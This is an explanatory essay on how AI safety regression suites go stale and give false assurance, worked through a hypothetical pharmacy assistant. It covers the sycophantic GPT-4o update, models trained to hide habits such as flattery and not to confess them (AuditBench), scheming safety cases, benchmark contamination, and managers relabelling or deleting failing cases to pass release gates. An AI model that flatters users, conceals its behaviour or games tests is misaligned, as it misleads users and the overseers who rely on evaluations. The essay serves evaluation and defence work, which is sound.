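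Under Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, published in 2026, a jailbreak's rating depends partly on when it is assessed. The five levels, from 0 to 4, are based on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can discover it. In one hypothetical example, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could find the flaw at the time, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak with the same output would rate 0.

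Ratings under this scale can also rise. A jailbreak that only one researcher knows about scores 0 for discoverability but gets the full score once somebody posts it online. A severity label from last year may therefore be too high or too low even if the company's policy hasn't changed.

### Relabelling failures away

One objection to revising labels often is that it gives a company many chances to downgrade failures instead of fixing them. In the retailer's case, a manager who wanted to meet a launch date could change the 12 critical labels to "high", and the release would pass the gate even though the assistant would still give teenagers the same advice.

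A company can have a strong incentive to rate a jailbreak as less severe when the finding threatens access to its model. In June 2026, US officials received reports that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken Claude Fable 5. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recounts that the Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from the model, and that Anthropic cut off public access entirely. Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It may have been right, but the exact severity remained contested.

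In Anthropic's draft scale, the score calculated from the four factors is a minimum, which reviewers may raise but not lower. This prevents them from overruling an inconvenient result. It doesn't prevent them from scoring the individual factors leniently, or a later assessment from finding that the attacker's other tools are now as capable.

Freezing the labels is also unsafe, because the retailer's release passed only because its labels hadn't changed. The retailer needs a record that makes changes of convenience easy to spot. Each label should have a date, a reason and the name of the person who approved it, preferably someone who isn't responsible for the launch. tianpan.co suggests storing when a person last confirmed that a case still matches the current rules, separately from when it last ran.

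The dashboard should also show the result under both sets of labels. For the retailer, it might show "98.0%, 12 critical failures under current labels, 0 under the previous ones". If the manager downgraded those 12 labels, it would show 0 under current labels and 12 under the previous ones, and anyone reading it could ask why. The retailer could also apply every increase in severity immediately but delay every reduction until after the next release. A manager could still lower a label for a good reason, but not to get the current version released.

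## How passing results mislead decision makers

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant passes all 300 cases on Monday, a manager approves the release, and on Friday the assistant gives a customer's address to a stranger. The suite may have missed a bug, as every test sometimes does. A suite that catches four weak assistants out of five will pass the fifth. The pharmacy may instead have had bad luck. If the assistant fails only once in a million conversations and Friday's was the one, the manager was probably right to approve it. Somebody may also have cheated, for example by deleting the cases that the assistant was failing.

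False assurance is confidence in a system's safety based on a result that would have looked much the same had the system been unsafe. If the stranger wrote in Bengali and every stored case is in English, the assistant would have scored 300/300 however badly it handled Bengali. This can happen without cheating, and running the suite again would not have revealed the problem. The manager's confidence on Monday would have been just as unfounded if no stranger had ever written.

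### Probative blindness

Safety engineers have studied this problem in older industries. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) uses the term "probative blindness" for a safety activity that gives people more confidence than is justified by what it reveals about real problems. One of its examples is the Boeing 787, which had two lithium battery failures in January 2013. The manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had CT-scanned every battery for stray debris and wrinkled windings, and had rejected less than 1%. Investigators later found that the scanners' resolution was too low to show either defect. When they took apart batteries from aircraft in service, they found numerous defects.

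Rae and Alexander set three conditions for probative blindness. An organisation must carry out a specific activity, people must intend or believe that it can provide new information about safety, and the decision makers' beliefs must stay the same afterwards. This excludes tests that nobody ran and warnings that leaders believed but did nothing about. The second condition means that the purpose of a regression run matters. An engineer who runs the 300 cases only to see whether old failures have returned isn't misled by a pass, but the same run becomes probatively blind when a release committee takes it as evidence about this month's attackers.

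The third condition is a little awkward, because a confident manager would also stay confident after a good test of a safe system. The condition should therefore depend on whether the test could have changed the manager's mind.

Probative blindness can look like cheating in hindsight. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing eleven people, its crew tested the cement seal at the bottom of the well by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe. The pressure kept rising afterward, a sign that the seal was leaking. The crew decided that a "bladder effect" was squeezing the pipe, repeated the test on a different pipe, and accepted that result. Their own lives depended on the answer, so it is hard to believe they were trying to fool anyone.

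Rae and Alexander studied four disasters, which they chose partly because investigators had left detailed records. Their study therefore can't show how often probative blindness occurs in projects that end well. They present their explanations of its causes as hypotheses.

### How much a pass should change a manager's mind

The value of a pass depends on how often an unsafe system would also have passed. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 30% chance that a new release has a serious weakness, and that a sound release passes the suite 95% of the time. If a weak release passes with probability $q$, Bayes' rule gives the chance of a weakness after a pass:

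$$P(\text{weak} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.3\,q}{0.3\,q + 0.7 \times 0.95}$$

If 300 of 1,000 releases are weak and 700 are sound, about 665 of the sound ones pass. A good suite that passes 20% of weak releases lets through 60 of them, so 60 of the 725 passing releases, or about 8%, are weak. An outdated suite that passes 90% of weak releases lets through 270, so 270 of the 935 passing releases, or about 29%, are weak. Since 30% of all the releases were weak before testing, the manager learns almost nothing from a pass.

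| Weak releases that pass | All releases that pass | Chance of weakness after a pass | Chance of weakness after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72.5% | 8.3% | 87.3% |
| 50% | 81.5% | 18.4% | 81.1% |
| 90% | 93.5% | 28.9% | 46.2% |
| 95% | 95.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

As the suite gets worse, the share of releases that pass rises from 72.5% to 93.5%, although the releases are no safer. A manager who sees the rising pass rate on a dashboard could easily mistake it for progress.

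A manager who trusts a pass on the old suite as much as when the suite was new believes the risk of a serious weakness is 8% when it is 29%. If better attackers then raise the risk before testing from 30% to 50%, a pass on the old suite lowers it only to about 49%, but the manager still believes it is 8%.

A long run of passes also adds little evidence of safety. If ten passes were independent evidence, even the outdated suite would lower the estimated risk from 30% to 20%. But re-running the same cases mostly repeats the same misses, so the estimate stays near 29%.

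All of these inputs are invented, and $q$ is the hardest to estimate because it requires trying the suite on systems with known weaknesses. Writing such numbers down may still be useful. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that a decision maker who hears that a system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" still has to ask how confident to be in that claim. It recommends expressing that confidence as a probability, partly because this helps a developer see which doubts matter most. For the pharmacy, a rough guess at $q$ would at least start a discussion about whether the suite could catch anything new.

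### The argument for false assurance

The general argument about outdated suites has four premises:

1. Leaders read the pass rate as a measure of present risk.
2. The suite records past failures.
3. The distance between past failures and present risk grows if nobody revises the suite.
4. The reported number does not show that distance.

If all four are true, leaders can stay confident while the risk rises.

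The evidence that leaders treat pass rates as guarantees is mostly testimony. CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre, held a workshop on AI testing with people from academia, government and industry. It reports that red-teaming indicates how a model might fail, but that people often treat this indicator as a guarantee. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that benchmark scores can become "de facto deployment justifications". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies and governments rely partly on evaluations for highly consequential release decisions, but such reliance can be sensible. A survey asking executives what they think a passing result means would be better evidence.

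Decision makers can guard against a misleading pass by also reading incident reports, listening to outside testers and looking at complaints. This is a good defence if the sources can fail separately. Suppose the pharmacy has two tests, each of which passes half of weak assistants and 95% of sound ones, and the chance of a weakness before testing is 30%. One pass lowers that chance to 18%, and passes on both lower it to about 11% if the tests' errors are independent. If the second result is a consultant's report based on the first, the chance may stay at 18%. More sources also help little if all of them are poor. Passes on three independent tests as poor as the outdated suite would leave the chance at about 27%.

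Sources that look separate may rest on the same evidence, as they did for the Boeing 787's batteries. GS Yuasa drove a nail through one battery cell to cause a short circuit, and concluded from this single documented test that the failure would not spread to other cells. Thales, which designed the battery system, used GS Yuasa's figures in its risk analysis. Boeing used Thales's analysis, and the US aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's. Rae and Alexander call this an inverted pyramid. An executive could have counted four organisations in agreement, although all four relied on the same test. That test was also out of date in a way, because GS Yuasa had run it in 2006 on a development version of the battery that did not have the final design.

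Outside review works better when reviewers examine the underlying evidence. Google DeepMind had written a safety case (a structured argument with evidence) that a model could not scheme, or pursue hidden aims of its own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applies the standards appropriate to a real deployment decision and finds that the evaluations only weakly confirmed the claims. The evaluations recorded how the model behaved in particular tasks, but the claims were that it lacked certain dangerous internal capabilities.

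Although a team can write test cases for attacks that nobody has tried, even people who design tests from scratch mostly cover what they already know. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test only predefined, known risks. Another 33 search for new examples of problems that researchers already understand, and only 2 look for unforeseen ones. A regression suite probably focuses even more on past problems. tianpan.co's *The Eval Set Is a Lagging Indicator* calls such a suite "a museum" and suggests reporting how many cases guard against old failures and how many look for new ones.

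The weakest premise is that the distance always grows, because some threats change slowly. The fake courier, for example, is a confidence trick that people have long used over the telephone to get other people's addresses. A suite that tests for such tricks might stay useful for years if the assistant and its rules don't change either. So the premise should say that the distance *can* grow, perhaps suddenly after a quiet period. A company facing a slow-moving threat can review its suite less often, but somebody still has to check occasionally that the threat hasn't sped up.

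A company can print a warning beside a reported number, as OpenAI did with its saturated test set for GPT-5, but such warnings seem to be the exception. Only 72 of the benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review include a statement of which risks they leave out. In *New Report*, a notice about its guidance on the statistics of AI evaluation, NIST also warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results may rest on unstated assumptions or fail to quantify uncertainty accurately.

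Test results can also differ from what users experience for reasons unrelated to the age of the tests. Testers often send their prompts through an API, the connection that programmers use, while most customers use a website or an app with its own instructions and filters. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) argues that an organisation with a single accuracy figure from one of these routes can't know whether the system its users get behaves the same way.

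The conclusion needs all four premises, so a company can avoid it by making any one of them false. Rewriting the suite takes a lot of work, but changing how people interpret its results takes very little. tianpan.co proposes reading a passing result as "no known failure class reappeared". A manager who reads a score of 300/300 that way has no false assurance, even if the suite is five years old.

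### What reports leave out

A summary of correct test results can still mislead, often because it averages them. Suppose the pharmacy tests two subjects with the same number of cases. The assistant is rude in 5% of the cases with angry customers and gives dangerous advice in 1% of the cases about doses, so the dashboard shows an average pass rate of 97%. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying each failure rate by how often the subject comes up in real use. If the assistant has a million conversations a year, and angry customers account for one in 1,000 and dose questions for one in 100, the pharmacy should expect about 50 rude replies and 100 dangerous ones. Dose questions have the higher pass rate but produce twice as many failures, and each failure is far worse.

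This correction works for ordinary users, but not for an attacker who can repeat a rare trick at will. It also leaves out severity, which 174 of the 210 benchmarks in the review don't grade.

Easy cases inflate the overall pass rate. Suppose 100 of the pharmacy's low-severity cases reflect current attacks and the assistant fails 30 of them, for a pass rate of 70%. If the suite also contains 900 old cases that the assistant never fails, it passes 970 out of 1,000, or 97%. The pharmacy requires 95% for low-severity cases, so the release passes. This happens whenever a team adds cases every month and never removes any, even if nobody intends it.

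A NASA risk estimate combined several such errors. Pieces of insulating foam had been breaking off the space shuttle's fuel tank during launches, some of them from a ramp on the left side. Before flight STS-113, a report put the chance of losing no foam from that area at 99%. According to Rae and Alexander, the calculation left out several known losses, averaged the left ramp with the right one, and treated flights with no record of a loss as flights with no loss. A later review estimated a 10% chance of losing the left ramp, ten times the risk the report implied. On the next flight, the ramp broke off and struck Columbia's wing, and the shuttle disintegrated on its return.

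While Columbia was still in orbit, engineers used a modelling tool called Crater to estimate the damage from a piece of foam that had struck it. The foam was well outside the range for which the tool had been validated. Crater predicted dangerous damage, but the engineers believed that the tool overestimated damage, so they judged it acceptable. They weren't confident in that judgment and asked for photographs, which they never received. Their doubts came across less strongly as the finding was passed up to the mission's managers. Engineers later told investigators that the managers had focused on the answer and not on its large uncertainties.

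The same thing can happen at the pharmacy without anyone writing anything false. A tester writes that the assistant passed 300 English cases, each run once, and that refunds were not tested. The team leader shortens this to "passed all regression tests", and the board sees only a green square next to the word "Safety".

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem and changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

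OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released a sycophantic model update. The results of its stored tests, especially those of behaviour, "generally looked good". In A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive reactions and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

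A newspaper investigation suggests that the warning was more specific. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that OpenAI's leaders had been receiving puzzling emails since March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. In the Khaleej Times version of the article, three employees say the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style.

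The problem was more a missing test than an outdated one. OpenAI never performed a sycophancy test, so in Rae and Alexander's terms the test's absence is not itself probative blindness. The update would also have passed a fully up-to-date set of jailbreak tests.

The A/B test is a better example of false assurance, because a good result may have made the problem more likely rather than less. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. Suppose 30% of updates flatter users too much, and users approve of 95% of those updates and 70% of the rest. Then 37% of the approved updates flatter too much, compared with 30% of all updates. On these invented figures, a good result in the A/B test is a reason to worry slightly more.

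OpenAI used several sources of evidence, but they were not independent. The update's training had rewarded responses partly according to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B tests used the same kind of ratings to judge the result. The expert testers were the source least tied to those ratings, and OpenAI overruled them. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, calls this the biggest miss. That judgement is easier to make afterwards. A few people's feeling that a model is slightly off is weak evidence at the time, and a company that stopped for every such feeling would release very little. Instead of stopping the release, OpenAI could have asked the testers what felt off and written a quick test for it.

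OpenAI promised to let qualitative warnings block a launch even when the numbers look good, and added sycophancy tests. By August, GPT-5's faster model scored 0.052 on a fixed set of messages, where lower is better, which was 64% below GPT-4o's 0.145. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early live traffic and found falls of 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. This rough agreement is some evidence that the fixed test reflects what users encounter, which the fixed test alone couldn't have shown.

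### A stress test that nobody revised

The clearest case of a test that failed because of its age comes from finance. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are two US companies that buy or guarantee home loans. From 2002 their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), ran a quarterly stress test to calculate whether each company had enough capital to absorb its losses and survive ten years of bad conditions. Prominent economists concluded, in a series published by Fannie Mae, that a company meeting this standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

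Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both reported more than enough capital to meet their regulator's stress-test rule in all 24 quarters that it was in force. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) rebuilt a central part of the test to find out why it had given no warning.

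OFHEO's model predicted how many borrowers would default, using factors such as the age of the loan, its size relative to the value of the house, and the chance that the house was now worth less than the debt. OFHEO fitted the model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never refitted it. Even when Frame and colleagues gave the model the true path of house prices, it predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default over two years. The actual figures were about 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008. The relationships between these factors and default had changed. In the older data, people who borrowed more than 90% of a house's value were about four times as likely to default as people who borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely.

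Frame and colleagues then asked what a maintained test would have shown. They refitted the model every quarter on the previous seven years of loans, and also tried a version that added data such as borrowers' credit scores and local unemployment. The table shows when each version's estimated losses would have exceeded the legal capital requirement of 0.45% for guaranteed loans.

| Version of the test | Losses first exceed 0.45% | Estimated losses at the takeover |
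|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original model | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Refitted every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.70% |
| Refitted, with extra information | Near the end of 2007 | About 3.70% |

The original test would have raised the alarm in the same quarter that the government took over.

One default-forecasting model's errors were fairly small from 2002 to 2006 and then grew dramatically. Anyone who compared its forecasts with recent defaults in 2005 would have found a modest error and might reasonably have left the model unchanged. A few years without large errors are therefore poor evidence that an old test still works.

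Refitting the model would have given only about a year's warning, because the test had other faults. House prices fell by 11% in its bad scenario, but by almost 18% in reality. Prices in the scenario also rose slightly for the first ten quarters, when new loans are most likely to default. With the real fall in prices and the best version of the model, estimated losses would have passed the limit in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the takeover. The test also covered only loans that the companies already held, and more than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007.

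Frame and colleagues studied only 30-year fixed-rate loans, about three-quarters of the companies' business, so they could not reproduce the official capital figures exactly. They also don't claim that an earlier alarm would have prevented the disaster, since forcing the companies to raise capital or lend less in 2007 might have made the wider crisis worse. They defend OFHEO on one point, arguing that a scenario milder than what later happens doesn't by itself make a test bad, because a test severe enough to rule out every failure could cost more than it saves.

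OFHEO had reasons for not changing the model. The law required it to describe the test in enough detail for anyone to run it, so it printed every equation and parameter in the government's official journal, and any material change would have been cumbersome. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, while OFHEO depended on Congress for its annual budget. Frame and colleagues believe that publishing the model turned the test into a compliance exercise and left the companies free to take risks that the model didn't capture well.

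Because the rule was published, Frame and colleagues could also rebuild the test and find its faults. Anyone who read the rule could have discovered how old the model was, but far more people saw the quarterly capital figures, which didn't show its age.

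## Auditing, replacing and retiring test cases

Nobody has read most of the pharmacy suite's 300 cases since a colleague filed them. To audit the suite, someone has to reread each case and ask seven questions about it.

| Question | How to find out | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the attack still plausible? | Ask the security team and read recent attack reports | Update the attack or retire it |
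| Does the product feature still exist? | Check the current list of tools | Archive the case |
| Does the expected answer match policy? | Read it next to the current rule | Rewrite it |
| Is the severity label current? | Ask whom a failure would harm today | Relabel, with a date and a reason |
| Is the grader right? | Give it responses with known verdicts | Repair it and regrade |
| Does the case differ from the others? | Compare the trick, the harm and the tool | Keep the best version |
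| Does any recent system fail it? | Run it several times on several models | Keep it only as a guard against old failures |

Some of these questions can be answered quickly. If the pharmacy has closed its loyalty scheme, the cases about stealing loyalty points can be archived. Plausibility takes more judgement, because an old trick like the courier's can still work. *MobileJailBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents that operate phones, admits a new case only after four reviews, one of which checks for a clear victim and a way for the loss to happen. An auditor can apply the same check to an old case.

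The quickest way to check a grader is to give it two responses with undisputed verdicts. In the courier case, a polite refusal should pass and "the yellow house across from the station" should fail. A grader can get these right and still be wrong about harder responses. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models by safety under different combinations of benchmark and scoring method. The highest- and lowest-ranked models hardly moved, but one in the middle moved across nine positions. When a release barely passes its gate, the result probably also depends on the benchmark and scoring method, so those are the results to regrade by hand.

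Statistics can help with the last two questions. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, borrowed a method from human testing that identifies uninformative exam questions. It estimates the chance that a model with safety level $\theta$ passes a given case:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $b$ is the case's difficulty, and $a$ measures how sharply the case separates models just above that level from models just below it. The information a case provides is $a^2P(1-P)$, which is largest when a model has an even chance of passing. The researchers fitted this formula to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen cases estimated the full score well, at 1% to 3% of the cost.

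Pruning a regression suite this way would be a mistake. If every system passes a case, $P$ is close to 1 and the information is close to zero, so the method would discard the cases that engineers have fixed. That makes sense for ranking models, but engineers use a regression suite to check that earlier fixes still work. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also point out that reproducing a long test's score with a short test does not show that the long test predicts safety in use. The pharmacy can find duplicates by reading the cases, and can use a separate line in its report for cases that no recent system fails.

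Suppose the auditors archive 30 cases about the loyalty scheme and 90 near-copies, rewrite 15 expected answers, and repair the grading of 10 more cases. The suite now has 180 cases, and its next score may be below 100% even though the assistant hasn't changed.

### Working back from incidents

To find missing cases, the auditor lists the past six months' incidents and red-team findings and looks for a stored case that resembles each, since reading the stored cases can't reveal what is missing. If 5 of 12 have a match, the suite covers less than half of the problems the pharmacy already knows about.

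Incidents in released versions are worth examining because each one got past the gate. The suite may have had no case for the attack, or it may have had one with a faulty grader or a severity label too low to block the release. Or the attack may work only one time in ten and have happened to fail on the day of the test. Adding a case after every incident fixes only the first of these problems.

### Two audits of coding tests

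OpenAI has published detailed figures on how many faulty cases an audit can find, though for a benchmark of programming skill rather than safety. The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, is a set of 500 tasks from real software projects, in which hidden tests check the model's code. OpenAI built it in 2024, with three experts reviewing each of 1,699 candidate tasks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description left out.

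OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, which means at least 16% of the benchmark was faulty.

Auditing only failures misses tests that accept bad work, as does reviewing the severity of failures. Checking passes can also reveal contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, an early sign that the model had seen some of the answers in training.

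OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that OpenAI then also audited SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200 broken tasks. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

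The agent review was weakest at finding the flaw that matters most for safety, which is tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. This was the main complaint about 9.4% of the benchmark in the engineers' review, but only 4.1% in the agent review. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so even by the agents' lower count of broken tasks, at least 7.7% of all tasks were broken ones that the models passed. A company that uses AI agents to audit its safety cases should have people read a sample of the passes.

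### When to audit, and who decides

A company can audit its test suite on fixed dates or in response to events. If it audits only on fixed dates, the average delay between a change and the next audit is half the interval, or three months for a half-yearly audit. If the pharmacy lets its assistant issue refunds in January, it should not have to wait until June to learn that no test case covers them.

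Audits that respond to events are faster, and each one can be small.

| Event | What to check first |
|---|---|
| New model | The grader, and whether the stored attacks still make sense against it |
| New tool | Missing cases, and old cases where the tool raises the possible harm |
| New policy | Expected answers and severity labels |
| Incident | Why the gate let it through |

But a review triggered by an event depends on somebody noticing the event, and attackers don't announce that they have moved from fake couriers to fake refund claims. A full reading once or twice a year catches some of what those reviews miss, so most companies probably need both. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar mixture for the EU's AI Office, which would issue notices about outdated benchmarks after scheduled reviews, and immediately when someone finds a critical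 flaw.

It is hard to decide who should be responsible for retiring a test, because the people who know it best often have reasons to keep it. San Joaquin and colleagues note that a benchmark's developers may resist retiring it to protect their past work and reputation, and that AI laboratories have little incentive to drop tests on which their own models do well. The researchers would let a government agency or an industry panel retire a benchmark without its developers' consent, with a right of appeal.

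The pharmacy can divide the work in a similar way. One named person is responsible for the suite and its audit dates. The security team judges whether attacks are plausible, and whoever writes the assistant's rules confirms the expected answers and labels. Someone who isn't responsible for the launch approves every removal, because deleting a failing case is the easiest way to pass a gate.

### Planting faults on purpose

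After this reading, the manager still doesn't know how many weak releases the suite would let through. Programmers can estimate this directly with mutation testing. As *Test vs Mutant* (2026) explains, they put small artificial faults into a program, run the tests on each faulty version, and calculate the share of versions that make a test fail.

The pharmacy's engineers could make ten weakened copies of the assistant and keep them away from customers. One copy's system prompt lacks the sentence about addresses. Another copy runs on the old model that the courier first fooled. A third issues refunds without checking who is asking, and a fourth no longer refuses requests in Bengali. The engineers put each copy through the suite and the release gate as if it were a real release. They also test the normal assistant, because a gate that blocks every release would stop all ten copies without detecting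 their weaknesses.

Suppose the gate blocks 4 of the 10. A weak release then has roughly a 60% chance of passing. With the same starting figures as in the earlier calculation, a pass lowers the chance of a serious weakness only from 30% to 21%:

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.95} \approx 0.21$$

This figure is rough because it comes from only ten copies. Catching 4 of 10 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 12% to 74%, which puts the chance that a weakness is present despite a pass between about 11% and 28%.

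It also matters which four copies the gate caught. Suppose five of the copies brought back old failures and five had new weaknesses, and the gate caught four of the first group and none of the second. The suite would be catching most old failures that return, and the gap that let one through should be fixed at once. But a pass would be very poor evidence that a model has no new weaknesses, and a total of "4 out of 10" would not show the difference between the two groups.

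Planted faults may not resemble real ones. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) summarises older studies of ordinary software, which found that carefully selected artificial faults give a good indication of how well tests catch real ones, while faults that people plant by hand can make a suite look worse than it is. The faults in the pharmacy's ten copies were planted by hand. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites a less encouraging result: among suites of the same size, those that catch more artificial faults are only slightly better at catching real ones. The score also depends on which faults the testers count. One figure in the same paper rises from 26% to 41% if it leaves out faults in code that no test ran. The pharmacy should count such faults, because its refunds can have a weakness even if the suite has no refund cases.

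In language models, the way a hidden habit is planted can change how often it is found by a factor of two. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a Meta model, each with one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit to it. Another AI model then investigated each version and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. Using only ordinary conversation, it found the habit in 35.5% of runs.

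Across the different sets of tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest versions, which were trained on documents about the habit, and 22.2% of the time on the hardest, which were trained on example conversations and trained more strongly not to confess. Both groups had the same 14 habits. Sheshadri and colleagues add that this kind of narrow training may leave traces that make all their models easier to catch than a model whose bad habits arose on their own.

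Their study tested an open-ended investigator, which, unlike a fixed suite, can follow up on a suspicion. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) is closer to the pharmacy's situation. It ran standard safety benchmarks on a deliberately flawed model. Of the four default benchmarks, only StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, detected the flaw, and only at one stage of training.

People who wrote a suite tend to think of faults that it can find, so someone else should plant the faults. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that outside parties can build flawed models to check a company's internal safety methods. The pharmacy could ask a consultant for ten weakened copies of its model and learn what was wrong with them only after running the suite.

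### Criteria for retiring a test

San Joaquin and colleagues list seven reasons to retire a benchmark, but they call the list incomplete and set no numerical thresholds. The examples here apply those reasons to the pharmacy.

| Reason | Example in a regression suite |
|---|---|
| Saturation | Every version scores 100% |
| Contamination | The cases are in the training data |
| Statistical bias | 250 of 300 cases expect a refusal, so refusing everything scores well |
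| Labelling errors | The grader passes the yellow house |
| Obsolete task | The loyalty scheme has closed |
| Invalid assumption | The cases assume that the assistant can't remember past conversations |
| Change of meaning | "Personal data" now includes landmarks |

Contamination and bias may require only partial retirement, in which the owner removes leaked cases or rebalances the set. Obsolete tasks and invalid assumptions usually call for retiring the whole test. For labelling errors, the decision depends on how many there are and where they occur. In MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, one study found errors in 6.49% of all questions but in 57% of the virology questions it analysed, so retiring the virology section makes more sense than retiring all of MMLU.

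The list's item on saturation applies less well to regression suites, because a saturated case may still detect the return of a fixed failure. In these suites, saturation is a reason to stop citing the score as evidence of progress, and perhaps to run the case less often.

Retiring a test then takes three steps: assessing it, reporting the decision and notifying the people who rely on it. The report should give the reasons, a timetable, a replacement if there is one, and advice on how to read old results, which is easy to forget. If a faulty grader affected 10 of the pharmacy's cases, last year's 300/300 may have been 290/300, and the managers who relied on it should know.

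One of the partly fictional sample reports in *Deprecating Benchmarks* allows six months between announcing a benchmark's retirement and retiring it. That is reasonable for a public benchmark with many users, but in a release gate, a case with a known false pass should stop counting the same day. San Joaquin and colleagues offer no data on whether retiring tests leads to better decisions, and they warn that it may not be enough on its own.

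### Regenerating the attacks

Writing replacements by hand is slow. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues automated the process in *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025). They used existing attack programs to turn 200 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench into a large pool of jailbreak prompts against four small open models. They kept the 500 prompts that succeeded against the most models and tested them on ten others.

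| Set of 500 prompts, or the full set if smaller | Average attack success | Pairs of models it could tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.4% | 75.6% |
| WildJailbreaks, an older jailbreak set | 63.2% | 86.7% |
| Random choice from the new pool | 53.1% | 86.7% |
| Prompts that beat the most models | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| Best prompts for each harmful request in turn | 73.3% | 84.4% |

Selection mattered as much as the attacks themselves, since prompts chosen at random from the same pool succeeded far less often. But the strongest set was worse at distinguishing between models, because prompts that succeed against nearly every model leave little room for scores to differ. It also covered only 77.5% of the original requests, while choosing the best prompts for each request covered all of them. A safety team should probably accept somewhat weaker attacks in return for full coverage.

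The team renews the test by running the process again, with newer attacks and models if it has them. When Zhang and colleagues built a second set with none of the first set's prompts, only 4 of the 45 pairs among the ten models changed order. So a company could replace every prompt and still get much the same ranking.

The process renews only the attacks. The 200 harmful requests stay the same until a person changes them, so a set regenerated every month could still miss refund fraud for years. The resulting prompts are also fixed, are only in English, and don't test for unnecessary refusals. Zhang and colleagues say that the method does not replace red-teaming. The pharmacy could use it to turn "get the assistant to reveal an address" into fifty current versions of that attack with little effort.

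### A price index for attacks

Abdelnabi and colleagues want security benchmarks to be updated regularly, much as statisticians who measure inflation change the basket of goods they track when people's buying habits change. New tasks could come from recently disclosed vulnerabilities or from contests with new rounds every few months. They also consider testing against real systems in current use, but such tests can do damage and nobody can repeat them exactly. As a compromise, they propose keeping a stable set of tasks for long-term comparison and adding a live set that changes.

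The pharmacy might keep 150 stable cases and replace another 50 every quarter. It should report the two scores separately. If the assistant passes all 150 stable cases and 41 of the 50 current ones, the combined score is 95.5%, but the score on current attacks is only 82%.

The comparison with prices doesn't extend to the weights, because statisticians can survey what households buy, but nobody has a comparable survey of attacks. A price index also rightly gives little weight to goods that hardly anyone buys, but a test suite shouldn't discount rare attacks in the same way, because an attack that only one person uses may do the most harm.

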